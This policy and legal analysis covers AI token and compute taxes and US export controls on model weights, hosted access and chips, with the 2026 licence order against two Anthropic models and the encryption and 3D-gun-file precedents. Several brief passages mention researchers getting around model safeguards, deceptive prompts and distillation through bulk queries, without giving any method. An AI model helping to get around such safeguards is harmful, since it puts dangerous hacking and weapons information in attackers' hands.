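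The disagreement over exempting businesses from a token tax is about the tax's purpose. An exemption makes sense if the tax is meant only to raise money, but a tax meant to discourage employers from replacing staff should cover business use. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, told Bloomberg Government that extending VAT to digital services it does not yet cover would be better than either version. His argument is strong if the goal is revenue, because a token tax on consumers looks much like a second VAT with a smaller base.

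The most specific American proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Three House Democrats introduced it in August, and the House sent it to two committees. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their AI revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and increase as it rises above that level. The tax on $100,000 of API sales would be $3,000, the same as under a 3% DST.

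*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) does not mention foreign providers. A tax on sales could in principle apply to Moonshot's own API as well as OpenAI's, though collecting it from a company with no American office would raise the problems that Indonesia has with VAT. For open-weight models, the bill would tax the company that deploys the model, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Few proposals try to tax the use of downloaded models. The tax office would have to learn that the company was running the model, put a value on tokens that nobody sold, and show that the purpose was to cut staff costs.

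Irwin and colleagues concede that their scheme has a gap for self-hosted models. They suggest registering advanced chips internationally and having the hardware report how its owner uses it, which would be a much larger undertaking than the tax.

Counting tokens is difficult even for hosted models. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, the count varies by language, and reasoning models use many tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the labs' figures, with a standard charge for each type of model if the checks fail. Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, since the tax office needs only the invoice. But that is a tax on revenue, and a lab that charges $20 a month for nearly unlimited use has no price per token to report.

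The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* compares token and compute taxes to the "bit tax" that some economists proposed in the 1990s, which would have charged internet users by the volume of data they sent. No major government adopted the bit tax.

### Taxes on computing power

A compute tax is easier to measure because data centres have owners, addresses and electricity meters. Senator Ron Wyden proposed in August 2026 to tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports a House bill that would charge data centres of more than one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. Its sponsor, Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxed use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Wyden made further proposals on data centres and wages in October, according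 to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

Such taxes also reach training, which a tax on sold tokens misses, but the country with the servers collects them. In the hosted case, A would collect all the tax, and customers in B would bear part of it. Suppose B adopted a 5% tax on data-centre receipts and the lab in the local-server case spent $40,000 of every $100,000 on rented machines. B would collect $2,000 until the lab moved the work to country C. A foreign lab that serves B from abroad would owe nothing, so the tax would favour it over any lab that computes in B.

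*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that taxes on electricity or water may lead companies to move their computing to cheaper jurisdictions. Faivre and Cen still support taxing AI, partly because tax offices already know how to collect and audit, and because the revenue could pay for government oversight of AI. Korinek and Lockwood oppose compute taxes for now and compare them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reconsider if AI systems came to run companies and reinvest the proceeds, leaving little human consumption to tax.

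Irwin and colleagues add a technical objection to taxing calculations directly. If a lab halves the calculations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, its tax on them also halves, although the text may replace just as much human work. This is a flaw if the aim is to tax lost jobs, but an advantage if the aim is to save electricity, because it rewards efficiency.

A small country that taxed tokens would probably face the threats that Canada faced, because most of the large sellers are American. Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries act together, and point to the EU, which adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU's size helps, but its members failed to agree on a common DST in 2019, when Ireland and several Nordic members opposed it, and EU tax laws still need every member's consent.

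## Export licences for weights, remote access and chips

A state that controls the export of an item can stop it from leaving whether the owner sells it, lends it or gives it away. Most of the taxes that governments have tried or proposed, by contrast, raise nothing from a free download, because it has no price. In the test cases, the power to control exports belongs mainly to A, the lab's home country. The United States has gone furthest in using export controls on AI, and has tried to apply them to weights, hosted access and the chips that models run on.

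### Item, destination, licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. According to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control commodities, software and technology when they are exported from the United States, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

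Suppose the American company Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to a university in B. It looks the chips up on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a number and technical thresholds. The most powerful AI chips have the number 3A090. Nvidia then checks whether items with that number need a licence for B, and whether BIS lists the university or its planned use as needing a licence in any country. If a licence is needed, Nvidia applies to BIS, which normally consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Most ordinary products have no number on the list and can be exported without a licence, unless they are going to an embargoed country or a restricted buyer.

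Software and technology can be exported without shipping anything physical. A company that emails controlled drawings to a factory abroad has exported them. Under US law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California is also treated as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

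BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence for a named item. The letter is confidential and takes effect without public consultation.

### A rule for weights that never took effect

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions have the best American models and the chips to train them. It added number 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this measure because a lab can count its operations, while there is no agreed way to measure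 how dangerous a model is.

The rule would have covered only the local-server case of the three test cases. A lab that copied its closed weights to its own servers in B would have needed a licence or an exception, even if no customer saw the file. In the hosted case the weights stay in A, so the lab would have exported nothing. The rule would not have covered the download case, because it excluded weights that the developer had published.

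Most of the obligations were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it and deleted number 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Commerce Control List now has no entry specifically for model weights.

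### Hosted access before June 2026

For seventeen years, BIS told companies that remote use was not an export. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it kept to that position in opinions of 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, but sending the same program abroad as a file was an export.

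The cloud industry relied on these opinions as it grew. They also closely fit hosted access to an AI model, because the customer never obtains the weights. Under them, a lab in A could sell to the firm in B without asking what country the firm's staff came from, as long as sanctions did not apply.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to voluntarily show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown flaws in software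 and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

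An API request shows the provider the user's account and network address, but not their nationality. A Canadian engineer in Texas may use the same account as her American colleagues. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Its other models stayed available.

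Commerce relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's title 50, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

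Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence provision is limited to particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner. The emerging technology provision has no country limit, but it applies only to technology, and Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item.

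Two weeks later Anthropic received a partial exemption. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that work with the company had yielded "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it again. In practice the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On the same day another American developer began releasing its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said the government had asked it to do this.

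On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, including the requirement for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case in July after access was restored. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The 2018 act exempts BIS from the statute under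 which courts ordinarily review agency decisions, so a future challenger would have to show that BIS lacked the power to act, not merely that it acted unreasonably.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the letter. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the models itself. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not given the letter the formal review a licence application would have received. He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, and this makes it hard to call that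 path entirely voluntary.

### Is access an export?

Commerce withdrew the order but did not give up the legal theory behind it, so the next lab to receive such a letter will have to argue the same question. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the letter as covering any "sending or taking of the model out of the United States". When customers use a hosted model remotely, the lab does not send or take the model anywhere. IAPS therefore finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use, although Anthropic clearly acted as if it did.

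To control access by a foreign user inside the United States, the government needs the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why a chat session is probably not a release. BIS said in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights or design. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights, however, probably does receive controlled technology if the model is controlled.

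The EAR also treat source code, which programmers write and read, differently from object code, which machines run and people can hardly read. Giving source code to a foreign national in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code cannot, even though a skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source. Harvard Law Review compares this with a hosted model, whose user receives even less, since the holder of object code at least has the whole program. The argument seems strong, but it covers only users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. A lab with a customer in B must therefore rely on the old cloud opinions.

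The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival lab sends a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. At Kimi K3's prices, the $100,000 in the hosted case would pay for millions of answers, a substantial training set. If enough queries reproduce much of a model's ability, there is little difference between using the model and obtaining it.

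The legal argument based on distillation has two weaknesses. First, distillation produces an imitation with different weights, which usually lacks some of the original's abilities. Second, the argument justifies controls on bulk users but not on ordinary foreign users. Limiting queries per customer and checking the identity of large account holders would meet the concern with far less disruption than a worldwide ban.

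Past practice also counts against the government, because companies relied on the cloud opinions and BIS still had all three on its website when it sent the letter. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not have it. That inference is a little weak, because legislatures often pass bills to remove doubts about a power that an agency may already have. Even so, the lab has the better case on the current text. The government's case is mainly practical. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in software gets most of what it needs from the model's answers and has little use for the weights.

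### Controlled information in the answers

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested an argument that avoids the question of access. If a model answers a question with instructions for making a controlled item, that answer may be controlled technology. The user receives it, so there is a release. Harvard Law Review argues that this cannot justify the June letter, which named the two models but did not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help to make.

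The general theory that export controls can cover what a model writes deserves more attention. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the separate weapons regulations that the State Department administers, define controlled information by its content. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that it makes no legal difference whether an engineer or a model wrote the information. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four leading American developers with an expert on the weapons rules. It asked plain questions and did not try to get past the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong, and it did not disclose the categories.

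If the theory holds, the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model and grants access to it. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even when a user used a deceptive prompt to get the answer.

The exclusion for published information covers many model answers, since much of the models' training data came from public websites. But a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and an answer sent to one customer is not published merely because anyone could have asked the same question.

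Compliance would be very difficult. Deciding whether one technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who will read it. In Just Security's examples, an answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A model that answers within seconds cannot reliably establish any of this. If it refused every question that might touch a controlled subject, it would be useless to many engineers, who could then turn to a Chinese model without such limits.

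Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, accept that no filter will catch everything, and consider whether foreign models already give the same answers, which they often do. The problem is easier inside the labs. Staff sometimes use new models before the developers have added safeguards, but a lab knows its employees' nationalities and can log what they ask. Universities and defence companies already manage foreign researchers' access this way.

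The outputs theory does not work when the firm in B downloads the weights. Once the firm runs them on its own machines, the lab in A neither sees nor sends the answers, and the firm cannot export to itself.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that Mayer Brown mentions, would add "remote access" to the 2018 act as a fourth kind of movement, beside export, re-export and in-country transfer. BIS could then require licences for it and punish violations. The sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Representative Bill Huizenga said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

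The House and the Senate have different texts, and the difference decides whether the act would cover AI models.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the 2018 act | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | The governments, companies and residents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Rental of basic computing infrastructure |
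| Hosted access to a model | Probably covered | Not covered |

Under the House text, the Commerce Secretary must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, a test that is fairly easy to meet. The text would give a letter like the one to Anthropic a much firmer basis, and such a letter could again apply to every foreigner. Before the vote, Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which describes the Senate text better than the House text.

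The Senate text excludes hosted models both because it is limited to items on the Commerce Control List, which no longer has an entry for weights, and because it covers only services that rent out bare machines. IAPS considers the second limit too narrow even for chips, because a Chinese lab could train a model on a managed platform, where the cloud company also supplies the software tools. It recommends covering such platforms. It has not recommended extending the text to finished software, which would include most chatbots, but it thinks that if Congress does so, the law should state exactly what BIS may and may not control. That seems wise after June, because the labs would be better off if BIS had a clear, limited power than a disputed one without limits.

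The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate version, *S. 3519* (U.S. Senate, 2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not voted by the end of July, when Freshfields reviewed the bill and thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. An earlier version died in the Senate after 2024. If this one does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

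### Chips in other countries' data centres

Without waiting for the Senate, the administration put an interim final rule into force through BIS on 19 November 2026. Such a rule applies at once, while the agency collects comments. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older rules have "AI", because an executive order requires the new term. The term does not imply that a system exceeds human ability, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

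American rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere else. But a Chinese lab could rent the same chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, and under the 2009 opinion the rental was not an export. IAPS cites a report that Chinese companies may rent the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips this way in 2026, which would raise their total supply of advanced computing power by about 60%.

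The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip and does not forbid renting as such. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that will give significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

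An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Renting that many would cost about $13 million a year, assuming $2 per chip per hour. An ordinary business is far below the threshold, but a company that trains or serves large models easily exceeds it. Training a model with 10^26 operations on 760 H100s would take more than four years at full speed, so the rule also covers clusters much smaller than those used for frontier training.

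Splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid the licence requirement, because BIS adds up data centres that share workloads over a network. To rent 670,000 H100s without any licence, Chinese companies would need about 880 separate sites, each just below the threshold.

The licence requirement can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in B buys chips for local customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese lab, it needs a licence for that change, even if it was not the original buyer. The rule can cover this change because the EAR count a new use within the same country as a transfer. The requirement also applies to American chips in a foreign-made server, although the EAR often disregard a small American share in a foreign product. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain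 a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Exporters, chip factories and data centres must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a data centre cannot protect itself by not asking. A new company in Singapore that wants 2,000 chips and will not name its shareholders should raise suspicion. BIS had already made such checks a condition of some chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers in China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of those to American customers.

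Among other exceptions, the November rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, might therefore be able to keep using foreign data centres for its recommender systems. The data centre would have to make sure that the same chips did not also train a language model, which may be hard to verify without monitoring the customer's work.

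BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

The November rule keeps much of the old position on cloud services. Ordinary use of hosted software is still not an export, and a Chinese firm that spends $100,000 a year on an American lab's API is, on its own, far below the threshold. Wiley therefore describes the change as a narrowing of the carve-out. Morrison Foerster is more worried about earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, because BIS makes assertions about their legality that the firm calls contestable. In guidance of 31 May (Bureau of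 Industry and Security, 2026), the agency had told legitimate data-centre operators that the existing rules did not require them to stop ongoing activities.

Chips are physical goods, so BIS can control them more easily than it can control remote access, but it still needs to find out who rents them in another country, and it has few inspectors abroad. Its main threat is to refuse future chips, which every large data centre needs. It also warned governments that they might face import restrictions or tougher licensing if they tolerate evasion. To keep getting American chips, B may therefore have to police its own cloud industry for the United States.

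Open weights leave a gap in this system too. If Moonshot rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to sell access to Kimi K3, the data centre needs a licence. If a Malaysian company downloads K3 and sells access from the same machines for its own profit, customers get the same Chinese model, but the remote access rule does not apply because Moonshot receives no computing power. Malaysia's own chip licence requirement does apply.

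## Published code: the encryption cases and open weights

A Malaysian company can download Kimi K3 and sell access to it partly because export law barely restricts software that is already public. US regulations exclude published software almost regardless of what it can do. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep controlling encryption software even after its authors had published it. That attempt is the closest precedent for requiring a licence for open weights.

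### A munition in a bookshop

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department's Munitions List covered strong encryption software along with tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence. The government feared that foreign armies and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. Companies could usually export only weak versions. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by having networked computers try them in turn.

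Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully take abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

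Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed the book but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in 1996. An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, and no court ever settled the dispute.

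### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to an article in the online publication Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper that described it. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts very rarely allow prior restraints.

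President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department in November 1996, while the case was pending. His order justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity", not by any information it conveyed. Commerce then denied encryption software its usual exclusion for published software, unless the code was in print. Patel ruled against the new regulations too.

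The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for completing an appeal, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. They also stressed that they were not ruling that all software is expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption code is mostly a tool and that few people use it to express ideas. In September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rules changed again before it could. Bernstein's victory is therefore not a precedent, although people often cite it as one.

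Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He lost his challenge to the encryption rules in the district court in 1998, but in April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the government may regulate it under a test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a rule serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules.

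### The liberalisation of 2000

The Commerce Department had dropped most of the controls three months earlier. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but foreign competition alone was reason enough.

A January 2000 rule let anyone export publicly available encryption source code after sending the government a copy or its internet address. The older text of the rule, on Casemine, applied even when the author charged a royalty on commercial products built with the code. Posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement except for code that uses unusual kinds of cryptography.

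### Files that make guns

A Texas group called Defense Distributed brought the question of whether export law can control a published file back to court. In 2012 it began posting files from which a 3D printer could make a plastic gun or its parts. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) recounts the dispute. In May 2013 the State Department told the group that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission, and the group took the files down. People had downloaded the best-known design about 100,000 times in two days, according to press reports, and copies stayed online.

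The group sued and asked the courts to let it post the files during the case. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that the group could publish later if it won, but that the government could never get the files back if it won after they had been released. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a dangerous model.

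The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the release. In January 2020 the government moved most of these files from the State Department to Commerce. The Seattle court blocked that too, until an appeals court overruled it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that Commerce had taken over. The Texas court dismissed the remaining federal claims in March 2023, mainly because the State Department no longer regulated the files. After ten years, no court had finally decided whether the government may require a licence for them.

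The Commerce rule is still in force. It covers a file posted online that is ready for a 3D printer or other machine to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. People can still post an ordinary drawing of a gun freely. The test is again what the file can do without further human work.

### What counts as published

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the current text of the exclusion. For a model file, it works in four steps:

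1. The file must be software or technology. The AI Diffusion Rule treated weights as technology.
2. It must be unclassified. A private lab's model nearly always is, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.
3. It must be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A public website is enough, as is a library or an open conference.
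4. It must not fall within the exceptions for encryption software and gun files.

A file that passes all four steps is outside the EAR, so no entry on the Commerce Control List applies to it, and BIS cannot use an is-informed letter to require a licence for it.

Most of the doubt about open weights concerns the third step, because developers often attach conditions. Microsoft told the government in 2024 that a model must be free and public "without limitation on distribution" to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) also says the answer depends on the licence. Copyright alone is not an obstacle, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).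 Moonshot's licence for K3 mostly passes the distribution test, since it limits how large companies may sell access to the model but lets people share the file. A lab that vetted every applicant and forbade them to pass the weights on would probably fail it.

Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic in the dispute over the June 2026 order. The argument seems weak for a hosted model, because Anthropic's customers could get answers from Fable 5 but the public never had the model itself.

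When BIS revised its definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because a site may be obscure and a file may stay up only briefly. Another warned of deliberate abuse, but BIS kept internet posting in the definition. BIS agreed that the definition does not address files posted by someone other than their rightful owner, and left those cases to other laws. So if a thief put a lab's closed weights online, it would be unclear whether the lab still needed a licence to export them.

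The AI Diffusion Rule kept the exclusion because nobody can contain weights after publication, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. This was odd from a security point of view, because the rule was stricter about a lab keeping weights on its own guarded servers abroad than about releasing them to the whole world.

### The download case before and after release

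Suppose the lab in A is American and plans to publish its weights. While the weights are still private, BIS has jurisdiction over them and could try to send the lab an is-informed letter. The letter would stop the lab from sending the weights privately to a partner in B, but it might not stop publication. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older official set of questions and answers, told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Uploading weights to a public website also makes them public.

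To be sure of stopping a first release, BIS would have to add model weights to the exceptions, as it did with gun files. It could do this quickly, since it put its November rule on chips into force without waiting for comments. The lab would then need a licence to publish, and its offices, staff and contracts in the United States would give it strong reasons to obey.

Suppose the lab uploads the file on Friday, the firm in B downloads it on Saturday, and BIS adds the exception on Monday. The lab and an American site such as Hugging Face could still have to remove the file. BIS might claim that the firm needs permission to pass its copy to a neighbour, but it would have no practical way to detect the transfer. The firm could also still run the model.

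A licence is therefore useful only before release, when people outside the lab may know little about the model. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework does not cover open-weight models, so the government may not see one before the public does.

### Are weights speech?

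Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code because programmers read it. Nobody reads weights that way. At one number a second, a person would need about 89,000 years to read K3's 2.8 trillion weights, and would learn almost nothing about how the model answers questions. Printing the weights as a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work either, because at 1,000 numbers a page K3 would fill 2.8 billion pages.

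Weights thus look more like a finished program than like the source code a programmer writes. They might still count as speech, since an appeals court in New York held in 2001 that even object code, the form in which a finished program runs, can be speech. That case concerned a program that unlocked films on DVDs, and the court still upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

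The Lawfare article that recounts Bernstein's case uses it to argue that there is no general right to distribute model weights. Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, because neither the company nor the user conceived them. But a law that restricts the tools people use to speak may still burden their speech, and courts then apply a weaker form of protection. Other writers in Lawfare agree that the answers are not human communication, but accept that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

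The opposing view, also published in Lawfare, is that rules aimed at language models would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. One argument for protecting weights is that scientists who study how models work internally need the weights and publish modified models as part of their findings, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. This argument is good for a university laboratory but less convincing for a company that publishes a product, though it would be hard to write a rule that separated the two.

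A court would most likely apply something close to intermediate scrutiny, as in Junger's case. Under that test, a limit on models that can break into computer systems would have a fair chance of being upheld if the government could show that the danger was real, but one on models that produce unwelcome political opinions would have almost no chance.

### Whether foreigners already have it

The case for controlling encryption failed partly because the mathematics was in textbooks, and a competent programmer abroad could write a good cipher in a few weeks without American help. Encryption is also mainly defensive. A bank that encrypts its payments does not make any other bank less safe, although the spread of encryption meant the government could read fewer messages.

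Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and knowing in outline how one works is not enough to rebuild it. In this respect, the comparison with encryption supports control. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them, but an attacker with the same model needs only one unrepaired flaw.

But foreign labs publish strong models too. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including K3, and cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Another Lawfare article reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models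 in 2026.

If the gap stays that size, an American licence could delay public access to a given hacking ability by perhaps half a year. That would help if software companies used the time to repair their products. Licensing an American model that is no better than K3 would not bring this benefit, so a sensible threshold would have to rise as the best foreign open model improves. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* summarises a 2024 US government report that recommended a similar approach, in which officials would measure the lag between closed and open models and restrict access if the evidence supported it.

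American law can do little when the publisher of open weights is foreign. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that under the Diffusion Rule, BIS claimed authority over some closed weights made abroad with chips that depended on American technology. BIS could in theory claim the same authority over open weights and require Moonshot to get an American licence before publishing. Moonshot would have little reason to apply, except to protect its supply of American chips. Rules against using foreign models in the United States fall under import law.

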